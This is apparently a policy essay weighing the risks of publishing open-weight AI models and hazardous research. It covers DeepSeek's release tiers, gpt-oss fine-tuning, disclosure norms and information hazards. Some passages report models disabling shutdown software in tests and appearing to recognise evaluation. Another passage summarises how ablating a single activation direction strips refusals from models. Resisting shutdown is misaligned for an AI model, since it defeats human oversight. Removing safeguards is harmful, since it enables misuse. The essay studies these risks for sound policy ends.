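"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to show how much risk published weights add beyond existing technology. Much of the early alarm came from tests that showed a model would answer a dangerous question but didn't check whether the answer was also available in a library.

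That was a fair criticism of the research in 2024, but it doesn't show that the marginal risk was small. It also doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is missing. Waiting for evidence of harm is riskier with open weights than with a hosted service, because published weights can't be recalled.

### Many small steps

A developer who looks only at marginal risk can also judge each release correctly but miss how much risk the releases add together. Take the same example, and suppose that each new open model raises the success rate by 2 points over the best open model before it. The first raises it from 6% to 8%, and the tenth brings it to 26%. A rule that allows any release adding no more than 2 points would permit all ten, even though together they more than quadruple the success rate. The same rule would block a single release that raised the rate from 6% to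 26%.

One reply is that a developer controls only its own releases, so if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, holding back gains a few weeks at most. Each developer can truthfully say this about the others, but the success rate still goes up. The reply supports an agreement among developers to limit releases, but it gives no reason to think the combined effect of those releases is harmless.

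A better fix is to keep two records. The first compares a new model with what is available today, which shows what this release adds. The second compares it with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022, which shows how much all the releases have added together. A regulator could then set a limit on that total.

### OpenAI trains its own model to do harm

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, because testing it as released would have revealed little about what a determined attacker could do with it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats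 and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in breaking into practice systems.

They then compared these versions with two sets of models. The first was closed models, including OpenAI's own o3, which outperformed the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both biology and hacking, "High" being the level at which its safety rules require stronger protections. This counts against the first premise, at least by OpenAI's definition of a dangerous capability.

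The second comparison, with other open-weight models, bears on the third premise. The researchers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than asking a finished chatbot dangerous questions and counting refusals, because it assumes that the safeguards are already gone. However, OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, and high scores on test questions don't show that someone could use the model to carry out an attack. The worst case may also have changed since August 2025, because people can combine a downloaded model with newer tools and training methods.

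The biology finding is one of the small steps described above. On a marginal view, a slight increase over the best open model is acceptable, but once OpenAI published gpt-oss, the next developer could compare its model with a slightly higher baseline.

### Novices in a laboratory

Test scores can't show whether a model helps a person who has to handle cells and chemicals. To study this directly, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with only the internet. In their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which ran from June to August 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main measure, registered beforehand, was how many people completed the whole workflow.

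The AI did not help on that measure. Four people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759, where the usual threshold is below 0.05), and there was no significant difference in any single task.

This result supports the view that practical skill is the main obstacle. About 19 in 20 participants failed with or without AI, so novices in mid-2025 still faced major obstacles even with the model's advice.

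It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the number of people who finished, from five to ten, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result.

The less decisive measures mostly suggested some benefit from AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction) to 2.62 times. They made this estimate after seeing the data, so it is more a reason to run a larger trial than a reliable finding. People with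 AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. The probability that this effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The trial measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, which is the step from 5% to 6% in the earlier illustration. It did not compare open models with closed ones. A null result is still indirectly relevant to open weights, because publishing the weights of a model that doesn't help anyone won't make it dangerous.

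The bigger limitation is that participants used the models available in mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. Open models follow closed ones so closely that a person can probably now download a better model than the participants used. The trial is good evidence about the models it tested, but it doesn't show much about whether current models would get a novice through the same five tasks.

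### Misuse on record

In December 2025, Transformer cited some reported cyberattacks involving DeepSeek's models but few concrete cases of serious harm. In the 2026 cases, it is clearer that misuse occurred than what open weights contributed to it.

In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published *Silent Brothers*, a study of about 175,000 computers that ran downloaded models and could be reached from the internet. They found hundreds of cases in which the operators had explicitly removed the models' safeguards. This supports the second premise, since it shows that people do remove safeguards in practice. But people also remove refusals for research or fiction, or because the refusals annoy them, so the number of cases isn't a count of crimes.

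A month later, Amazon's security team described an actual attack in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). A Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills and that commercial AI services had made up for this. The victims had left their firewalls exposed with weak passwords, and the attacker usually moved on from better-defended networks. A separate analysis on the security blog Cyber and Ramen identified two of the models as DeepSeek and Claude.

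This case is strong evidence for the first premise of the misuse argument, since a low-skilled person did damage on a large scale. It is poor evidence for the third, because the attacker used DeepSeek alongside Claude, which is a closed model. If DeepSeek had never published any weights, the attacker would still have had Claude and could have paid for DeepSeek's own hosted service.

The published cases also give a lopsided view of how much misuse there is. A company that hosts a model can find an attacker in its records and publish a report. When a criminal runs a model on their own computer, nobody has such records, and the victim may never learn which model was used, or whether one was used at all. We would therefore expect few published cases involving open-weight models whether such misuse was rare or common.

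### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

Until recently, most Chinese developers published weights without much public discussion of these premises. The same Bulgarian article cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from the nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, about 31. In late 2025, DeepSeek had no public safety framework, according to a Future of Life Institute review described in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

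On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of a policy that sets conditions for releasing its models. It hasn't announced that it will close any particular model, and it says it remains committed to open weights.

According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, DeepSeek assesses whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer access through its website and API, so approval for the website doesn't mean that anyone may download the model.

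DeepSeek then examines the model in four risk areas:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to change what people believe or do on a large scale;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer the model, change it or shut it down.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, sets out three steps for assessing a model in each area: determining what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

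The three questions matter differently for hosted and downloadable models. On DeepSeek's own servers, a model that could help with an attack but nearly always refuses may be safe enough. That isn't enough for a downloadable model, so DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish with the service-level safeguards switched off, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

A test with the filters off shows how the model behaves when someone first downloads it. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss was more demanding because the researchers also retrained the model to do harm. Only a test of that kind shows how the model behaves after an attacker has tried to remove the refusals trained into its weights.

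Next, DeepSeek compares the model's abilities in each area with those of existing models and places it in one of three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe the tiers in English.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
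|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the safety assessments that apply to it |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the risk is to DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same analysis has to show a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally, and the committee has to approve |

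The frontier here means the best models that companies offer through channels they control. A *red line* is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the *safety margin* is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after all safeguards. At L2, DeepSeek also prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much risk the model adds, both on its own and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek doesn't go ahead with the release. It can then pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

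### A tier defined by other people's models

The L1 tier applies a marginal-risk rule. A model falls in this tier when people can already download something more capable in the same area. In the earlier illustration, the best open model gives an 8% success rate, so a model that gives 7% is no use to a misuser who can get either.

This is sensible as far as it goes. If DeepSeek held back a model worse than one already on Hugging Face, it would hurt researchers and businesses without hindering criminals. Comparing models area by area is also better than using a general ranking, since a model can trail the leaders overall and still be unusually good at hacking.

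But misusers also care about what hardware a model needs. A model slightly less capable than the best open one, but able to run on an ordinary laptop, would give the ability to people who can't afford a rack of graphics chips. It would count as L1 but could still have a real marginal risk.

L1 also depends on what other companies do. If a careless rival publishes a model that is very good at designing pathogens, every DeepSeek model slightly worse than that one drops into the lowest tier. In a report on Chinese AI systems, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls for judging risk by what a system can do, and not only by how far it is behind other systems (CNAS, 2026).

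The upper boundary also moves. If DeepSeek finishes a model that equals the best closed model at hacking, that model is L3. If DeepSeek then waits six months to publish it while closed developers release something better, the same model becomes L2. The delay may help defenders, but the model has the same capabilities and is no less dangerous in itself.

The strictest tier, L3, may rarely apply. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. If DeepSeek's models stay that far behind, they will fall under L3 only if they are unusually strong in one of the four areas. Most of the difficult decisions will be about L2.

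DeepSeek has partly addressed these objections. L2 requires a red-line analysis, and a red line is an absolute limit. The record of cumulative contribution can also address the problem of many small steps, if DeepSeek measures it from a fixed starting point and blocks a release when the total is high. L1 models must also pass safety assessments but don't need the red-line analysis, so the absolute limit is weakest for the models that DeepSeek can release most easily.

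### Who checks the margin

Much depends on the red lines, and they are not very precise. DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape. That is probably honest, since nobody has good data on how often attacks succeed. But with red lines this imprecise, two competent people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether there is any margin.

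DeepSeek's own ethics committee decides whether to approve a release. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. So the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to make it. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly keep their self-imposed safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests.

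Outsiders will see part of the reasoning. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each model. The card must confirm that the assessment took place, name the risk areas it covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. Readers can check that these reasons are consistent with the summary. They can't check the margin itself without knowing where DeepSeek drew the red line and how it estimated the remaining risk from test scores, and the policy requires only an internal record of the margin.

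DeepSeek has allowed outside scrutiny before. It paid Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro and agreed not to revise or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The report included some unwelcome results, such as the model sometimes resisting attempts to shut it down, which suggests that DeepSeek kept to the agreement. However, Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* mentions that Concordia has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Huawei.

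Fangcun AI, another safety group in Beijing, tested the newer V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when it received only a warning of the shutdown, and in 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. DeepSeek's own tests could have the same weakness, in which case an internal margin based on them would be smaller than it looks.

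Fangcun tested the model through the public API, so its results could not show whether DeepSeek should have published the weights. To judge that, an outside evaluator has to test the model before the release and without the safeguards. Tencent came close to this when it had Fangcun and a second company, Alice, assess the risks of its Hy4 model before publishing the weights. DeepSeek could do the same with an L3 model by showing an outside evaluator the red line, the test results and how it calculated the margin while the release can still be stopped.

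## When publishing a discovery helps defenders more than attackers

An outside evaluator can test a finished model and advise against releasing it. A research finding is harder to judge this way because it may fit in a few pages and does nothing until somebody applies it. If someone publishes a way to break a cipher, thieves can use it to read other people's messages, but everyone who relies on the cipher can also learn that they need to replace it. The *offence–defence balance* of a piece of knowledge is whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

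The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war, where it describes how easy attack is compared with defence. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied it to research papers. They considered only deliberate misuse, not accidents. They also left out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

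### What attackers gain

Attackers gain nothing from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may well be able to repeat an AI experiment without help, but most fraudsters can't, so the publication still helps them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set aside the common argument that if they don't publish, another group soon will, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Unlike judging a release by its marginal risk, this approach doesn't take a rival's release into account, and it avoids the problem of many small steps that each look harmless but may together cause harm. But it is more useful for writing a field's rules than for predicting what one group would achieve by not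 publishing.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read, which depends on whether they understand the paper and on how much money, equipment and further knowledge they would need. Even defensive research can help them, since a forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a system for detecting fake text.

The people who gain most from a published finding are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps strong teams that had almost found it themselves. Code helps weaker teams that couldn't write it from the description, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

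Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can publish the result but withhold the code, share the details only with other scientists, or put extra work into defensive tools and release those first. Withholding the code may not help for long, because a paper often prompts others to write their own.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also know about a discovery before it is published. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, a paper warning about it tells them little, but learning about one of a system's many hidden weaknesses is more useful. Some defenders are large technology companies whose own AI researchers may be more likely than any attacker to make the discovery independently.

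Learning of a discovery helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many more people would start working on a solution, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it would be to put in place. A website's owner can protect every visitor by fixing a flaw in one place, whereas fixing a flaw in a type of door lock requires someone to visit every door that uses it.

Invented numbers can show how these factors combine. Suppose 50 attackers could use a new method, and each one who learns it does 1 unit of harm a year. If 60% of them would learn it anyway, publication informs the other 20 and adds 20 units of harm. Suppose also that total harm without publication is 100 units a year, including the harm done by the first 30 attackers. If publication lets defenders cut those 100 units by 30%, the total falls to 100 + 20 − 30 = 90. If they can cut them by only 10%,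 the total rises to 110. In this example, publication reduces total harm only if it lets defenders cut existing harm by more than 20%.

Changing what each side would have known anyway can reverse either result:

| Illustration | Yearly harm without publication | Yearly harm with publication |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders cut existing harm by 30% | 100 | 90 |
| Defenders cut it by 10% | 100 | 110 |
| Defenders cut it by 10%, and 90% of attackers would have learned the method anyway | 100 | 95 |
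| Defenders cut it by 30%, but would have managed 20% without the publication | 80 | 90 |

In the last row, defenders end up with the same protection as in the first, but publishing is a mistake because they would have gained most of that protection without it. People who argue for publication often point out that attackers could find the method themselves, but they should also ask whether defenders could.

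The timing of publication also affects the total harm. Suppose the 30% cut needs a fix that takes six months to build. If the researcher publishes immediately, harm is 60 units in the first half of the year and 45 in the second, a total of 105. If the researcher first tells only the people who can build the fix, and publishes once it is in place, harm is 50 units in the first half and 45 in the second, a total of 95. Giving defenders this head start is standard practice in computer security.

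### Ciphers, keys and patches

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures its design. Cryptographers now use the term *Kerckhoffs's principle* for the idea that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except the key.

The principle works because an army that loses a key can issue a new one, but would have to replace all its equipment if it had relied on a secret design that leaked. Since designs do leak, it is safer to publish them early and let outsiders look for weaknesses.

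Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. People often shorten this to "security through obscurity doesn't work" and apply it to AI, where it fits hosted models better than downloadable ones. A downloadable model has no key to replace, because the file contains everything a user needs. The developer of a hosted model could describe its safety filters publicly, keep the exact settings secret and change them when someone finds a way through.

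*Coordinated disclosure* is the usual way to handle flaws in software. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, which is normally 90 days for Google's Project Zero team. The maker writes a fix, called a *patch*, and sends it to users, and then the researcher publishes the details. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem, because the researcher will publish the details even if the patch isn't ready.

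Publishing a software flaw tends to favour defenders, as Shevlane and Dafoe explain, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Software also has a constant supply of flaws that attackers can find without help.

Publishing a flaw can do harm when there is no patch for it. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key for a whole building. He wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing would have been normal in his own field, computer security. Nuclear research is a more extreme case. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs, but it would not have helped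 anyone build better shelters. Biology falls between these cases, because researchers can develop vaccines against some viruses but still have none for HIV. Whether a vaccine can be developed also matters for the 2012 influenza papers, which governments tried to keep partly secret.

### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. It withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security, where it is another name for coordinated disclosure.

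Critics of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 also drew the analogy with computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, to help researchers study the threat and build defences. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team published the code for building it, gave the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

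A software maker can use a delay in publication to repair a program, but people who read news or product reviews can't install an update that makes them immune to fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this problem is common in AI, because AI imitates people and so can be used to exploit the ways people normally trust each other. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The fraud relied on employees recognising their boss by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to remove.

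*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) proposed using Grover itself to detect fake articles. It reported that the model could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. This is good evidence that releasing an attacker's tool can help defenders. However, the paper also found that if a forger discards the articles the detector catches, the remaining ones are harder to detect, unless the detector trains on many of them. Detectors can also be difficult to use. To catch the fake chief executive, a phone company might have had to monitor its customers' calls, and it would have flagged some real people.

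By November 2019, OpenAI had released the largest version of GPT-2 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may have been too weak to attract many criminals, so this doesn't show that the delay worked. But OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, so the delay wasn't necessarily pointless. The Brown students' copy is better evidence on independent discovery, because two people outside OpenAI were able to rebuild the model. A propaganda agency could presumably have done the same, but it is less clear that the average spammer could.

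Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would probably increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion depends on the kind of misuse, which has changed since 2020. Many current worries about AI are about hacking, and coordinated disclosure suits software flaws found by AI, provided the maker can write patches as fast as AI finds the flaws. It is still poorly suited to new ways of impersonating people, as it was in 2019.

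### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's reported use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 is perhaps the clearest case of a published model helping a defender. Publishing GLM-5.2 added no harm in this attack, because OpenAI's agents already had their own models, but it reduced some of the existing harm, because Hugging Face couldn't get the help it needed from closed models.

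This may not be true of other attacks. A small criminal gang may lack only a powerful model, which GLM-5.2 could provide. Hugging Face also runs the main website for sharing open models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that open models protect people. If closed developers could quickly verify a company under attack and lift their restrictions for it, the company could get the same help without everyone else getting it too.

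### Anthropic's lattice papers

In late 2026, AI companies twice had to decide whether to publish a finding about encryption. Anthropic published one, and in the other case AI companies told the US government and kept the details private.

Anthropic's finding concerned *structured lattices*, many-dimensional grids of points whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on them to protect data against future *quantum computers*, which use quantum physics to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. Unreleased Claude models helped find a new quantum method for solving some of the underlying problems.

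The method is a theoretical advance with no practical use at present. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains why. Apart from smaller factors, the running time is n^(poly(k) · log n), where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed and n grows, the running time rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add security by raising k, so the slower growth in n doesn't help break them. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

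Publishing therefore gave attackers almost nothing they could use. Defenders learned that relying on structured lattices alone would be unwise. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems to make replacing a scheme quick. Anthropic's other results also strengthened the case for *unstructured* lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit.

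The balance could still change, since CIRG expects the method to improve soon. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, nevertheless wants people with the best AI models to keep trying to break encryption. He said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that nothing would make us trust it more. This is Kerckhoffs's argument again, and it is strongest now, while organisations are moving to the new standards and can still choose different ones.

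Anthropic followed most of the steps of coordinated disclosure. It shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and gave drafts to the US government. But rumours spread that an AI company had broken the encryption the internet relies on. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026).

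That is a fair complaint. Once the rumours started, Anthropic could have said, without revealing the method, that the result posed no practical threat. Experts would still have had the two weeks to check the work.

### The discoveries nobody published

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, warned that discoveries disclosed by AI companies affect the security of encryption currently in use. The NSA didn't name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

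The government issued two statements that day, 2 December, that differ in tone. In one, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum* encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers. In the other, the NSA, the White House's cyber director and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency jointly said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the currently used encryption that the discoveries affect.

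The Business Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. They also had different audiences. Military secrets may need protection for decades, so a weakness that takes years to exploit is already urgent for the people who guard them. This may explain the difference, but the agencies haven't confirmed it.

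At first it was unclear whether the warning was about Anthropic's papers. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) noted that the NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged, which would be odd if it were worried about them. A US official then said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times ran as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

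In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods it doesn't approve for these systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but it didn't say anyone had broken them.

Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call to upgrade as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" that was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet. So at least one company that could help fix the problem had been told about it, as coordinated disclosure requires.

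A further report had appeared by 4 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause this research, and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Neither company nor the NSA had confirmed or denied this. The article also cites a Financial Times claim that private breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning.

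### How long a secret has to last

Outsiders don't know what the companies found, so they can't judge how dangerous publication would be, but they can judge how quickly defenders could respond. The existing post-quantum standards provide a fix, but installing it everywhere will take years. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the deadlines for systems covered by the government's June memo. By the end of 2030, agencies must change how their most important systems establish keys, and by the end of 2031, how those systems sign data. The other systems have until 2035. The work is slow partly because many applications and devices come with their own encryption, so organisations have to update each one separately.

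If an unpublished discovery would let people break encryption in use today, publishing it now would help attackers for years before most defenders had the fix. A 90-day disclosure deadline, which makes sense for web browser flaws, would be reckless here.

Patches also can't prevent some of the damage. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A hospital that upgrades its encryption next year protects its new records, but not copies of old ones already stolen. A published method for breaking the old encryption would help whoever holds those copies.

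But the companies can't count on keeping the secret until 2035. If AI models at more than one company found such weaknesses, other models will probably find them too. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months on several general and hacking measures. Nobody seems to have measured the gap in cryptographic research, but if it is similar, secrecy may delay attackers by only months, while the upgrade takes years. Thieves could shorten that delay by stealing the findings from the companies, a risk that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises.

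It therefore seems sensible to tell the government and the companies that run the internet, while urging everyone else to upgrade. The main drawback is that everyone else has to act on trust, because outside cryptographers can't check whether the danger is real or whether the recommended replacements are safe from it. Bitcoin fell close to a two-year low on 3 December, after a warning that left its holders unable to tell whether they were at risk.

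AI companies would reduce this problem if they did as CIRG suggests and shared what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. Defenders could use a list of systems that withstood a serious attempt to decide which systems to switch to. The list could save attackers some effort, but it wouldn't give them a working method.

### When the warning is itself a clue

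A warning can help attackers even when it leaves out the method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the kinds it describes, a *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to facts that are already available.

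The encryption companies withheld the data but revealed part of the idea. A rival intelligence service now knows that AI models have found weaknesses serious enough for a government warning, so it has good reason to use computing power to look for them. The NSA's list of methods to remove may also help it decide where to look, although even before any AI company came forward, the agency had reasons to want some of those methods removed. Saying nothing would have avoided this, but then hardly anyone would have hurried to upgrade.

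OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published a description of the model and samples of its writing. People who wanted to copy the model learned that the approach worked, which is often the most expensive thing to find out.

### Findings about how models work

Bostrom's categories also apply to *interpretability* research, which studies how a network produces its answers. The main worry there is that a finding about how models work could help a well-meaning company build a more capable model before anyone knows how to control it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, by contrast, deals with attackers who intend harm, and it deliberately leaves out cases in which people use a technology carelessly.

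Researchers debated this in 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares supported the research but urged researchers to keep it private if it began to reveal how to make AI significantly more capable. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought the answer depended on the finding. They suggested publishing work widely unless it could greatly increase AI capabilities, in which case a small, trusted group should see it first.

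The case for publishing is that the field is young and needs more researchers, and newcomers learn from papers. Researchers are also more likely to repeat mistakes when they can't read each other's results. Secrecy makes errors harder to catch, which matters a great deal because companies may one day rely on these methods to decide whether a model is safe.

The concern about capabilities has some basis, though, because an interpretability finding has helped other researchers build a better network. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same thing will follow it again. Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* used a test of this ability to work out why a newer type of network was worse at language than the standard type, then designed a new component to fix the problem. This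 doesn't show that the finding sped up the field by much, because most leading models continued to use the standard type.

Misuse can also follow directly from a finding. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single direction in the activations that controlled whether the model refused. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing it from a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 of computing.

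The paper gave attackers convenience more than a new ability, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Defenders learned how fragile refusals are, which helps them train the next model and decide whether to publish its weights. Both effects may be fairly small, and it is hard to say which is larger.

AI companies have mostly decided by topic whether to publish such research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It does publish interpretability research, and in 2025 it released tools for tracing the steps a model takes towards an answer. In 2024, Google DeepMind published *Gemma Scope*, a collection of tools for examining the activations of its Gemma models.

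A rule based on topic is easy to follow, but it would have allowed publication of the research on induction heads. Hobbhahn and Chan's approach of judging each finding would be more likely to flag a case like that, if reviewers could foresee how other people would use the finding. In 2022, few people would have expected a study of how models repeat patterns to help design a new kind of network.

### Twenty groups with the same finding

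Even careful review can fail when many groups make the same discovery, because any one group can publish it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper of that name.

Suppose 20 well-meaning groups have each found something that would be better kept private, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 5 groups it would be 23%, and with 50 it would be 92%. The outcome depends on the group that most underestimates the danger, even if all the others are right.

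Real groups read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always erred together, the chance of publication would be only 5%. The true chance is probably between 5% and what it would be if the groups decided independently, but it still rises as more groups make the discovery.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that a group in this position should give weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision or following a majority vote. If publishing requires the support of at least two of the 20 groups, the chance of a mistake falls from 64% to 26%. Requiring three lowers it to about 8%.

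The same reasoning applies when groups can block useful work. Suppose the finding should be published, but any of the 20 groups can block it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that someone blocks it is again 64%. Letting the most worried group decide will lead to as many mistakes as letting the least worried group decide, but the mistakes will be harder to notice because nobody sees the defences that people would have built.

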